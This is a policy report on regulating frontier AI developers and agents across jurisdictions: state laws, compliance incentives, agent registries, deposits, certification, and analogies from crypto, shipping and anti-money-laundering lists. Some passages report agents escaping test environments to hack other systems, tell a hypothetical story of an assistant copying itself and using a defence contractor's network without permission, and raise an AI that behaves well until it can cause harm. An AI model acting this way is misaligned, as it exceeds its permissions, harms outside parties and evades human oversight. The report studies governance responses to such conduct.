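California, New York and Illinois have similar laws for the largest developers. The dates and duties below come from The Paypers and from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

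| Law | In force from | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 |

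SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, earn more than $500 million a year. New York uses the same revenue figure. A conglomerate such as Alibaba easily exceeds it, but a start-up with a popular free model may not.

The penalties are small by European standards. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of that revenue.

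SB 53 also leaves out many serious incidents. LawAI notes that a developer must report the theft of a model's weights, or the loss of control over a model, only if somebody dies or is injured. The reporting duty doesn't cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and more efficient training methods will probably soon produce models that outperform today's best while staying below that threshold. California's governor has ordered state agencies to recommend a broader definition. LawAI wants the duty to cover all of a large developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training.

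SB 53 defines a developer by the model it trains, so a company with no American office can fall under it. To enforce the law against such a company, California would have to convince a court that it had deliberately done business in the state. Selling subscriptions to Californians would be good evidence of that, while posting model weights online for free would be much weaker. New York and Illinois face the same constitutional limit, and all three states would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no money in the country.

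The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Illinois passed its law after that order, and by November 2026 New York had opened registration for developers under the RAISE Act.

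### When does a foreign developer comply?

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2024), in *AI Regulation*, treat the contest between governments and AI companies as a game. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, each company chooses whether to comply or evade. The government can then tolerate the evasion or step up enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad, and the company can respond by leaving the market. Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible results within a country:

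- The government doesn't regulate, because it sees little harm, finds enforcement too expensive or has come under the industry's influence.
- Companies comply and adapt their products to local rules.
- Some companies comply while others evade, and the products that break the rules stay on sale.
- Companies leave, as Google did in China to avoid its censorship rules.

Suppose U earns €10 million a year in the EU before compliance costs and risks a €15 million fine if it evades the rules. To choose what to do, U might compare its profit from complying, its expected profit from evading, and the zero it would earn by leaving the EU.

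| Chance that U actually pays the fine | Compliance costs €4 million | Compliance costs €12 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Evades | Evades |
| 50% | Complies | Evades |
| 80% | Complies | Leaves |

Raising the maximum fine does little to make U comply if it has nothing in the EU for a regulator to seize. Blocking its sales can work better. With compliance costs of €4 million, U would rather comply once evasion puts more than 40% of its European revenue at risk, even if it never pays a fine. But if U gives its model away and earns nothing in Europe, neither threat gives it much reason to comply.

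### Will EU rules become the world standard?

Lancieri and colleagues also describe four ways in which the world as a whole could develop:

- Many countries keep their own rules and tolerate some evasion.
- Governments harmonise their rules through treaties or by recognising one another's.
- One powerful market sets the standard for everyone, which scholars call the "Brussels effect".
- Countries insist on separate rules at any cost, and companies have to build separate products or abandon some markets.

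Lancieri and colleagues doubt that EU rules will set the standard, at least in the short to medium term, because governments now treat AI as a matter of security and industrial policy. In 2025 the US government was moving towards lighter rules that suited its own companies, while China kept strict control over data and foreign AI. Apple and Meta had both held back AI products in Europe rather than apply European rules everywhere. Lancieri and colleagues expect countries to act independently on the matters they care about most and to cooperate selectively with allies.

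The opposing argument is that a company will follow the strictest important rule everywhere if separate versions of its product cost too much. Apple moved its phones to USB-C charging worldwide after the EU required it. Some AI rules could spread the same way. Once R has tested a model for dangerous capabilities to satisfy the EU, customers in Brazil and India benefit from the same test at no extra cost. A filter need not spread, because R can switch it on for European users only.

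The code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the act provides some support for this. The Commission says most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed it. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before the act's model rules applied, so their signatures don't show that the EU changed how they test. The first published list of signatories, in August 2025, included no leading Chinese developer. European rules may therefore spread among companies that want European customers without reaching the developers R worries about most.

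### What happened to DeepSeek?

The best-known cases against foreign developers come from privacy and consumer law. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

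South Korea had more success. Its privacy regulator suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app in February 2025. The company had appointed a local representative that month, and the app returned in April after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending users' data to China or withdraw its app. When DeepSeek did neither, the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content in June 2025, which left the two companies to decide whether to remove it.

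DeepSeek did eventually cooperate with Italy's competition authority, which closed a case about false answers in January 2026 after the company made binding commitments to warn users more clearly. A better warning costs very little, while the privacy regulators' demands could have meant changing where DeepSeek keeps its data. This fits the example above, in which U complies when doing so is cheap.

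None of these regulators required a safety test or got DeepSeek's models removed from the internet. Anyone in Italy could still download the weights and run them without sending data to China. Running them this way solved the privacy problem but did not prevent misuse.

Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition and has no office in the EU, has been just as hard to reach. Privacy regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined it a total of about €90 million between 2022 and 2024. Clearview called the Dutch fine unenforceable, and the Dutch regulator began looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible.

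### Does enforcement fall on the firms that are easiest to reach?

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the act's research exemption covers such tests. But Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could answer that an agent that breaks into another company's computers is being tested in those conditions.

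Both companies are easy to enforce against because they have large European businesses to lose and published much of the evidence themselves. According to LawAI, the Commission has also said that it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code of practice, though it promises them "increased trust" in return. The AI Office has much less to check when a developer doesn't sign the code or disclose anything.

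A regulator that cared only about risk might well start with these companies too, because their agents broke into real systems and American chatbots dominate the European market. If the Commission knew about a similar incident at a developer with no European business and left it alone, that would be evidence of bias.

The more immediate danger is that developers learn to disclose less. If R's incident reports lead to investigations while U stays silent without consequence, R has a reason to read its reporting duties as narrowly as it can. LawAI suggests shielding developers from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do, or at least treating them as acting in good faith. This protection would have to not cover the harm itself, or a developer could escape responsibility for a break-in just by reporting it.

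## Can platforms, cloud providers and payment systems keep out agents that do not meet the rules?

A cloud company or card network can turn U away without winning a court case or collecting a fine, so gatekeepers could help where regulators can't enforce the rules. But a refusal works only if the gatekeeper can recognise U's agent and U can't get the same service elsewhere.

### Conditions for entering an agent market

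In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose a market that admits only agents that meet certain conditions. Each agent, and any agent it created, would have a permanent cryptographic identity tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. The market would keep a record of each agent's behaviour and quickly block any that breached trust.

Before taking on high-stakes work, an agent would also have to pay a deposit. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the victim or to an insurance pool. Agents would need certificates showing that they met minimum safety standards, and insurers could refuse to cover agents without adequate controls.

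The market would be separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, except for a few controlled connections. Agents would get outside data through vetted gateways, and a person would approve actions such as payments before they took effect.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue for this separation because a crisis among AI agents could spread to the rest of the economy. They compare it to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs appear to have set off a sudden market collapse faster than people could react. They suggest, among other measures, a separate currency for agents, with some human oversight when anyone exchanges it for ordinary money. U would then have to pass a checkpoint before it could spend its earnings outside the agent economy.

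The researchers also point out that no single company or government decides how open the agent economy is. A market with strict entry conditions could lose business to one without them, so gatekeepers also face a collective action problem. They expect a largely open agent economy to emerge unless someone deliberately builds something else.

### What would remove U's cost advantage?

In the bank example, R's certified agent costs 10 a task and fails 1% of the time, while U's agent costs 8 a task and fails 5% of the time. Each failure causes 100 in damage. The table adds the average cost of each entry condition to the sellers' existing costs.

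| Entry condition | R's cost per task | U's cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 |
| Verified legal owner | Just over 10 | Just over 8 |
| Deposit of 50, lost after any failure | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Deposit of 100, lost after any failure | 11 | 13 |
| Insurance priced for each agent | 11 | 13 |
| Insurance at one price of 3 for everyone | 13 | 11 |
| Human review of every task, at a cost of 3 | 13 | 11 |
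| Certificate that requires the same checks as R's | 10 | 10 |

A deposit removes U's advantage when the extra money U loses through failures equals the 2 it saves:

(0.05 − 0.01) × deposit = 2

The deposit must therefore be 50 per task. Making both sellers liable for half the damage would have the same effect, but only if courts could collect from U. The market already holds the deposit, so it can pay the victim even if no court can make U's owner pay.

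The deposit has to be larger if some failures go unpunished. If the overseer noticed only half of each agent's failures, the deposit would have to be 100. Under the actual proposal, an agent wouldn't lose its deposit for an honest mistake, so if the overseer found negligence in half of U's failures and none of R's, the deposit would have to be 80.

A market would do better to set the deposit equal to the damage a failure could cause, though no practical deposit would cover a catastrophe. U could then keep low-stakes work that it does more cheaply, because the deposit would be small. But a firm doing 1,000 tasks at once with a deposit of 100 on each would have 100,000 tied up, which could shut out a careful start-up.

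Insurance ties up less money, but it helps R only if the insurer can tell the agents apart. U's advantage disappears once its premium is 2 higher than R's. Trout lists ways for insurers to make customers more careful, such as monitoring them, setting premiums individually and refusing to pay after gross negligence. But he notes that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to treat safety as a box-checking exercise.

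Trout expects insurance to improve safety most for catastrophes that harm outsiders, and much less for small risks and product faults, where market pressure already helps. He therefore recommends a narrow insurance requirement for a few major AI developers, ideally met through a specialised insurer that they own together. He would not let a developer meet it through an insurer that it owns alone. The requirement might help with an agent that could bring down a power grid, but it would do little to prevent an agent from misreading company filings.

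Reputation does not change either firm's costs, but it helps the bank judge what it is buying. One buyer may not see a failure in 20 tasks, but a shared record of 1,000 tasks per agent would show about 50 failures for U's agent and 10 for R's, if buyers noticed and reported them. The record has to be tied to the agent's owner, because otherwise U could escape a bad record by relaunching its agent under another name.

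Human review can make U's agent more attractive, because the reviewers do the safety work that U skipped. If reviewers caught 80% of failures, the total cost per task, including the remaining damage, would be 13.2 for R's agent and 12 for U's. If the market let certified agents skip the review, R's total would fall to 11 and the bank would choose R. Reviewing less would also help with another problem that Tomašev and colleagues raise, that agents may act too often for people to check everything.

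### What do gatekeepers check today?

Platforms, cloud providers and payment systems mostly check who their users are, and seldom check whether those users' agents are safe. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, note that payment companies already screen merchants' identity and risk, and that companies selling software access through APIs authenticate their users. A card network's rules can therefore apply to U as a seller.

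Card companies already run a kind of reputation system. Mastercard keeps a list of merchants that banks have dropped for reasons such as fraud or too many disputed payments. The list includes the merchants' owners, and other banks check it before they accept a new merchant. But a buyer who disputes a card payment can usually recover only the price. If both agents charged 10 a task and refunded every failure, refunds would cost R an average of 0.1 per task and U 0.5, which would reduce U's cost advantage only from 2 to 1.6.

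Visa's and Mastercard's agent payment systems register an agent before it can pay with a customer's card. The web infrastructure company Cloudflare supports a related standard called Web Bot Auth. An agent signs its requests to a website with a private cryptographic key, and the website checks the signature against a public key published by the agent's operator. A valid signature shows which operator sent the request, so the site can block that operator later. However, a dangerous agent can also have a valid signature.

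App stores set rules about content and privacy. Since November 2025, Apple has required apps to tell users and get their permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI. Google requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive results. Neither rule requires a test of how often an agent fails or cheats. App stores can remove an app, as they did with DeepSeek's in Italy, but an agent that other agents hire over the internet doesn't need an app.

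Cloud companies usually know who pays for an account, and their terms let them close it for misuse. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed stricter rules that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

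The proposal had not become a final rule by the end of 2025. President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting duty that January, but his own 2021 order on identity checks remained in place. In May 2025 the department warned cloud companies that they might need an export licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training a model for weapons or military intelligence. The warning makes some checks prudent but does not impose a general duty to identify customers. Even if adopted, the 2024 proposal would only have required a cloud company to find out who U was, without requiring U to test anything.

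### Why voluntary checks leave gaps

Arbel and colleagues expect many businesses to demand identification from agents even if no law requires it, because the businesses will want somebody to sue if a deal goes wrong. But they think this won't be enough. Their first reason is that many victims never chose to deal with an agent. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, for example, had no chance to check its credentials.

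An agent can also lie about who it is. In the article's opening story, set in 2030, an AI assistant offers to speed up a user's home internet connection, and the user agrees. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells the user that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. An agent calling itself a particular version of Claude approved the plan, but nobody admits to running it, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

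Sometimes both sides want secrecy. A money launderer and an agent that moves the money won't ask each other for identification. Arbel and colleagues add that ordinary businesses may also prefer not to look closely, since checks cost money and drive away customers, and a business is harder to blame for a problem it didn't know about. The bank might prefer this too if it bears only a fifth of the damage and U's agent is cheaper.

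Some of these arguments against gatekeepers are stronger than others. A payment company can still stop a deal that both sides want to hide, if it handles the payment. Gatekeepers can do least for the pedestrian, because they would ban the car's operator only after the accident.

### How would a registry of agents work?

Arbel and colleagues want a public registry that every agent must join before it takes significant actions. Each entry would be an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. An A-corp could own property, sign contracts and be sued. Its human owners would be on record, but the other party to an ordinary deal wouldn't necessarily learn their names, just as a shop can accept a valid card and leave the cardholder's identity to the bank.

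When the bank's agent wants to hire a helper, the check would work like this:

1. The helper presents a credential signed with its A-corp's private key.
2. The bank's agent checks the signature against the public key in the registry, which should take a fraction of a second.
3. It checks what the helper may do. The registry might let it make commitments of up to $10,000, in one market, until a certain date.
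4. If the deal goes beyond those limits, the check fails.

Web browsers already make billions of similar checks a day to confirm they have reached the right website. Making people use the registry is harder. Arbel and colleagues would require agents to register and businesses to check their credentials. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm, and anyone who presented a false credential could face civil or criminal penalties. Arbel and colleagues would accept a lighter version limited to high-risk areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

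Shared liability would put pressure on U through the bank, which courts can reach. Suppose the bank had to pay for all the damage done by an unregistered agent but only a fifth of the damage done by a registered one. U's unregistered agent would then cost the bank 13 a task, compared with 10.2 for R's registered agent. But U could register, and its agent would then cost the bank only 9. Registration would identify U's owner, but U's agent would be no safer and would keep its price advantage.

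Knowing who owns an A-corp helps victims only if they can collect compensation. An A-corp's own property could serve the same purpose as a deposit, and Arbel and colleagues expect some customers to avoid A-corps that couldn't pay for the damage they might cause. But if U's A-corp has no money and its owner lives in a permissive jurisdiction, the victim has little chance of collecting, even knowing who the owner is. Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries could recognise one another's A-corps, provided these met minimum standards. A country could then refuse A-corps from a registry whose requirements were too weak.

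Letting AI systems accumulate property is also dangerous, because one might behave well until it had enough resources to cause harm. Arbel and colleagues reply that an A-corp's assets would be visible and could be legally confiscated, whereas an agent without an A-corp would look for less visible ways to acquire assets. This argument is weaker if the agent can move its money before anybody notices a problem.

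### When does a certificate become a barrier?

A certificate can also protect R from gatekeepers. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) consider an agent that a customer sends into their own account, for example to compare prices on a shopping site. If the platform can block any agent, developers have less reason to invest in good ones, because the platform can demand a share of the proceeds once the work is done. If the customer can send in any agent, developers have too little reason to prevent harm to the platform and other people.

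They propose a compromise in which the platform can't refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but may refuse an uncertified one. To get a certificate, the developer must bring its agent's risk below a set limit. In their model,

Risk = ρ0 ÷ (1 + ρ1 × i)

where i is the developer's investment, ρ0 is the risk with no investment, and ρ1 measures how effectively investment reduces risk. With the paper's baseline value of 2 for ρ1, an investment of 0.5 halves the risk, an investment of 1 cuts it to a third, and an investment of 2 cuts it to a fifth. Costs rise with the square of investment, so cutting risk to a fifth costs 16 times as much as halving it.

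A developer applies for a certificate if guaranteed access is worth more to it than the fee and the cost of compliance combined. Suppose access is worth 3.5 to each of three developers, which would have to spend 1, 2 and 4 respectively to meet the standard. With a fee of 1, the first two apply. If the platform raises the fee to 2 without changing the standard, only the first applies. The higher fee keeps out the second developer's agent, which could have met the standard, without improving safety.

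Zhang and Xu warn that certification becomes an entry barrier when it is unnecessarily expensive, secretive or discriminatory, or when platforms control it without outside review. They want standards to be published and developers that fail certification to be able to appeal. They would also make each certificate specific to a task, so that an agent certified to compare products wouldn't automatically be allowed to buy them.

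Their simulations make a stronger case for protecting access than for reducing risk. In a version loosely based on online shopping, with an assumed market of $50 billion a year, certification produced gains of $3.73 billion from developers investing more in useful agents and only $0.05 billion directly from lower risk. Zhang and Xu stress that these figures illustrate the model and don't estimate any real market. The proposal also allows a platform to turn U away but doesn't require it to, and a platform that earned a commission on U's sales might not want to.

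### Who controls the gatekeepers?

Platforms know their own weaknesses better than an outside certifier would, but many also sell AI products. In November 2025, Amazon, which has its own shopping assistant, sued the AI company Perplexity to stop Perplexity's browser agent from shopping on Amazon's site for customers. Such a platform can have both a real security concern and a commercial reason to exaggerate it. Zhang and Xu think a government certifier would be less biased but might update its standards too slowly. They prefer independent auditors under public oversight, at least where a platform competes with the agents it judges.

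Tomašev and colleagues worry that somebody could capture the central systems that identify, block and punish agents. A powerful company, or a group of agents working together, could then switch off the safeguards or turn them against competitors. If there were a single registry, whoever controlled it could let U in and shut R out everywhere at once.

Having many gatekeepers reduces that danger but makes it easier for U to find a careless one. If U needs only one of five cloud companies to accept it, and each independently has a 10% chance of being careless, U has a 41% chance of getting in. Several gatekeepers therefore need to apply the same minimum conditions, and somebody else needs to check that they do.

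### What happened with the cryptocurrency travel rule?

Cryptocurrency exchanges have already tried to apply an identity rule that didn't bind everyone they dealt with. The "travel rule" requires exchanges and similar firms, which regulators call virtual asset service providers (VASPs), to collect information about a payment's sender and recipient and pass it to the firm at the other end. The rule comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The FATF extended its standards to cryptocurrency in 2018 and adopted the detailed requirements in 2019, but each country has to write them into its own law.

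Countries adopted the rule at different times, so an exchange could be bound by it while the firm receiving its customer's money was not. The industry calls this the "sunrise issue", a term that Taylor Wessing's *Virtual asset regulation around the world* explains. The exchange could refuse the transfer and perhaps lose the customer, or send the money without being sure that the other firm would handle the information properly.

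FATF (2026) surveyed governments on their progress. The number that answered varied from year to year.

| Year of survey | Jurisdictions with a travel rule law | Share of those answering |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 35 | 39% |
| 2024 | 65 | 69% |
| 2025 | 85 | 73% |
| 2026 | 91 | 83% |

FATF found that 55 of the 91 jurisdictions with a law had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action under it. In its July 2026 statement, FATF said that firms operating from abroad remained a problem. About a third of jurisdictions with licensing rules required some of these firms to get a licence too.

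Many compliant exchanges became stricter about their counterparties. In a 2021 survey by Notabene, which sells travel rule software, 18% of firms had suspended all transactions until they were ready to comply. Others kept sending money while the rest of the industry caught up. Notabene's *VASPs ensure compliance where the Travel Rule is a licensing deal breaker* reports that the share of firms willing to send travel rule transfers to any counterparty, without specific criteria, fell from 52% in 2023 to 29% in 2024. The share that checked whether the other firm was regulated rose from 4% to 9%.

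In the next survey, of 91 firms, 15.4% blocked withdrawals until they had confirmed the recipient's details, up from 2.9% a year earlier (CoinDesk, 2025). All 91 firms planned to comply with the travel rule by the end of 2025. Notabene's *State of Crypto Travel Rule* (2025) concluded that compliance was "now directly tied to reaching your counterparties".

This suggests that an entry condition can spread once enough firms insist on it. R and the bank could put similar pressure on U by refusing to deal with unidentified agents. But new laws were taking effect in many countries at the same time, so we can't tell from the surveys how much of the change came from pressure between firms. Notabene's customers and contacts may also take compliance more seriously than the rest of the industry, and blocking withdrawals was still unusual even among the firms it surveyed.

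Technical differences also held back the travel rule. In Notabene's *2024 Travel Rule compliance*, 37% of firms said they had received no travel rule requests from others, partly because firms used systems that couldn't communicate with each other. The sunrise issue rose from the third to the second most important obstacle that year, even as more countries passed laws. AI agents could face the same technical problem if Visa, Cloudflare and a national registry used incompatible credentials.

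Some foreign providers also pose as individual customers. FATF tells exchanges to look for them, and to restrict or end the riskiest relationships. AI developers have a similar problem with resellers that open thousands of false accounts.

The most determined offenders built their own infrastructure. FATF describes a financial group based in Cambodia that laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025. After the issuer of a digital currency froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the group, the group launched its own currency and advertised that nobody could freeze it. People can also avoid exchanges by sending cryptocurrency directly between wallets they control. An AI developer's customers can do much the same by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own computers, where no cloud company or payment network has to approve it.

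## Can governments close the gap together?

Cloud companies and card networks may be unable to restrict an open-weight model, but its developer still has staff and an office in a country whose government can regulate it. If that government enforced the same safety rules as R's government, U would gain nothing from its location. But a government may have good reasons not to enforce those rules.

### Why would a government choose weak rules?

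Suppose U is choosing a country to move to. It would bring its host country 10 in investment and taxes, but its products do 30 in damage worldwide, including 3 to people in the host country. The host gains 7, while the world as a whole loses 20. Turning U away might not help, because U could move to a neighboring country and sell to the same people. The first country would then miss out on the 10 and still suffer the 3.

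Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, fears a race to the bottom. In the university's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, he compares AI developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. But he names no developer that has moved to avoid a safety rule, and moving doesn't help if the rule depends on where the customers are.

Some governments advertise how lightly they regulate AI. Japan's government has said it wants the country to be the most AI-friendly in the world, and its 2025 AI law sets no penalties for companies. *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI*, a 2025 opinion article from Human Progress, recommends Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as "flags of convenience" for AI start-ups. The term comes from shipping, where owners register their ships in countries with lower taxes and lighter rules. But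 the article mostly praises these places for low taxes, grants and easy incorporation, and Estonia has to apply the EU AI Act.

Human Progress welcomes this competition, arguing that governments, like hamburger chains, serve people better when customers can go elsewhere. Another argument for it is that nobody knows which AI rules work best, and when states such as New York and California set different deadlines for reporting incidents, people can compare the results. The American judge Louis Brandeis made the classic version of this argument in 1932, when he wrote that a state could try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country".

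That condition often fails for AI. U's host would judge its light rules a success, because 27 of the 30 in damage happens elsewhere. Competition between governments is therefore more likely to produce good rules for hiring software, which mostly harms people where employers use it, than for models that could help someone make a weapon.

### Four ways to cooperate

| Design | What members do | What outsiders face |
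|---|---|---|
| Common minimum standards | Require the same basic tests and accept one another's results | They must pass the tests to sell in member countries |
| Certification of whole countries | Enforce the standards at home and refuse AI products from uncertified countries | They lose members' markets, and perhaps their supply of advanced chips |
| Border charge | Charge foreign developers for the compliance costs they avoided | They pay, or prove that they did equivalent work |
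| Shared safety tools | Pay for tests and safeguards and give them away | Nothing |

Governments can agree on common minimum standards for what a safety test must cover. Each government then approves testing bodies, and every member accepts a result from any of them. If R sells in five countries and each requires its own test at a cost of 10, mutual recognition cuts R's bill from 50 to 10. This reduces U's cost advantage even if U never joins. Marwala would add a "governance passport", an auditable record of how a developer trained, tested and monitored its model, as a condition of market access.

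If governments accept one another's AI tests, developers may all go to the most lenient tester. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, guards against this by having its testing bodies review one another, but it also bars countries from repeating a test. AI regulators would probably want to keep the right to make spot checks.

**Certification of whole countries.** Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave the supervision of companies to national regulators. It would work like this:

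1. The organisation sets minimum standards with national regulators.
2. Each country writes the standards into its law and supervises its own developers.
3. The organisation checks whether the country has adopted the standards and can enforce them.
4. Certified countries refuse products that have AI from an uncertified country anywhere in their supply chain. They can also stop exporting advanced chips to uncertified countries.
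5. After some lead time, a country that doesn't apply these trade rules loses its own certificate.

The last step addresses free-riding among governments. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement is costly, so each government would rather leave it to the others. Under this step, a government that failed to punish a violator would lose access to members' markets. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the agreement harder to launch, and that if one major market left, others might follow.

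One example of a proposed standard would require licences for models trained with more than 10^24 operations, for the firms that train them and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. DeepSeek V3 used more than three times the proposed computing threshold, but only about a third of the computation that triggers the EU's strictest rules. Smaller countries could ask the organisation to monitor firms on their behalf.

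The import rule is broad. If China were uncertified, Anysphere couldn't sell Composer 2 in member countries, because it built the model on Kimi. The rule would also cover ordinary goods developed with uncertified AI, and a customs officer can't tell by looking at a car whether its engineers used Kimi. A rule limited to AI products and services would be easier to enforce.

Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. A United Nations agency audits each country's oversight of its airlines, and the United States can ban airlines from countries that fall short. Trager and colleagues note that accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded the agency, to 23 in 2019, even though the number of passengers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must account for part of the decline.

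In the bank example, U saves 2 per task by skipping safety checks and certification. A border charge of 2 would raise its cost to R's 10 and make the competition fairer, but U's agent would still fail 5% of the time. The charge improves safety only if U can avoid it by testing. If the charge is slightly more than 2 and certified agents are exempt, testing becomes cheaper for U than paying the charge.

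Governments would struggle to set the right charge because developers seldom publish their compliance costs. A charge based only on the running cost of safety filters would be too small for most customers to notice, and it would raise nothing from a model that U gives away.

**Shared safety tools.** Governments could jointly fund free tools, which can make testing cheap enough to be worthwhile for U. Britain's AISI has offered Inspect, its software for testing AI models, for free since 2024. Governments can offer U such tools without the agreement of U's own government.

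But free tools can't compensate U for a delayed launch or for customers it turns away. Governments also can't safely publish every test, because a detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon might itself help someone make one.

### Inspecting ships from lax countries

Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Hong Kong register more than half of the world's merchant shipping capacity. Countries can inspect any ship that visits their ports, whatever flag it flies. European countries and Canada coordinate these inspections under a 1982 agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. Inspectors can hold a dangerous ship in port until its owner fixes it.

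The Paris MoU (2026) also publishes White, Grey and Black Lists of flags, based on three years of inspections and detentions and covering every flag with at least 30 inspections. Ships rated high risk face an inspection every five or six months, while low-risk ships may go two or three years without one. Shipowners therefore lose time and money by using a flag with a poor record, which gives them a reason to register elsewhere. In 2018 the White List had 41 flags, the Grey List 18 and the Black List 14, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*.

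Governments care about these lists. Panamanian officials publicised their registry's return to the White List after a period on the Grey List (The Maritime Executive, *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU “White List”*). The evidence that inspections prevent accidents is weaker. The Tokyo MoU, the equivalent body for Asia and the Pacific, inspected 19,980 ships in 2025 and credits its inspections with helping to eliminate substandard shipping. It points to a falling casualty rate that correlates strongly with the detention rate (*Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*), but the same correlation would appear if something other than inspections had made ships safer.

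Substandard ships also haven't disappeared. The Paris MoU (2026) reported that the detention rate in its region rose from 4.03% in 2024 to 4.18% in 2025, and that the number of ships banned from ports rose to 19. Some owners use forged certificates or sail under a false flag. The Maritime Executive's *CREA* reports that a European crackdown on falsely flagged ships carrying Russian oil is getting results.

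Ship inspections work because ships have to enter ports, where inspectors can board them. Open-weight models are easier to inspect in one way, since any government can download U's model and test it without U's permission. A public list of results could warn banks and cloud companies, as the Paris lists warn shippers. But inspectors can't detain a model that people have already copied. A list of models would be more useful than a list of countries, because few countries have 30 advanced models to inspect and models from a single developer can differ greatly.

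Governments can also abuse inspections. The head of the US Federal Maritime Commission has accused China of targeting Panamanian-flagged ships with inspections, according to The Maritime Executive's *FMC Chair Concerned China is Weaponizing Inspections of Panama-Flag Ships*. A government could similarly fail a foreign AI model for political reasons, so the test and its results would have to be open to outside review.

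### Lists of countries that tolerate money laundering

FATF, the body behind the cryptocurrency travel rule, also judges whole countries. Experts from other governments read a country's laws, visit its authorities and assess whether the system works in practice. FATF then names countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list", and the worst on a "black list". In 2025 the black list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

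The grey list carries no automatic penalty, but banks check it and become more cautious about the countries on it. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being on the list reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The United Arab Emirates, which Human Progress described as a haven for AI, joined the list in 2022 and left in 2024 after tightening its enforcement.

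Trager and colleagues report that compliance with FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but caution that nobody can easily measure whether money laundering fell. Countries can pass a law and then do little with it, as most of those with a travel rule had done by 2026. Powerful countries may also escape FATF's lists. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but had not put it on either list by the end of 2025.

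Banks keep records of payments and report suspicious ones, so assessors can spot weak enforcement by comparing those reports with the investigations that followed. AI regulators have only begun to collect incident reports. An assessor could still check how many models a regulator had tested, what it found and whether it had ever delayed a release. That would work for certifying countries, provided they let the assessors in.

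### The EU's carbon border charge

Since January 2026 the EU has applied a carbon charge to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers will start buying the necessary certificates in February 2027. The charge is meant to match what European producers pay for their emissions, and it deducts any carbon price that the foreign producer has already paid:

Charge = emissions × (EU carbon price − carbon price paid abroad)

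Suppose making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the EU carbon price is €70 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and the producer has already paid €20 per tonne at home. The full charge on that tonne of steel is 2 × (70 − 20) = €100. Importers will pay less than this at first, because European producers still receive some free emission permits, which the EU is phasing out by 2034.

The deduction gives foreign governments a reason to set their own carbon price, because they then keep the money. Turkey passed a law in 2025 to create a carbon market, and China extended its market to steel, cement and aluminium that year. Both had other reasons to act, and it is too early to know how much the charge has reduced emissions or leakage. Russia challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2025.

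Officials can estimate a steel plant's emissions from its fuel and output. If an importer has no reliable data, the EU applies a default figure, which is usually unfavourable. AI safety has no unit like a tonne of carbon, so regulators can't calculate a comparable charge. But they could adopt a similar default and treat a model as dangerous until its developer provides test results.

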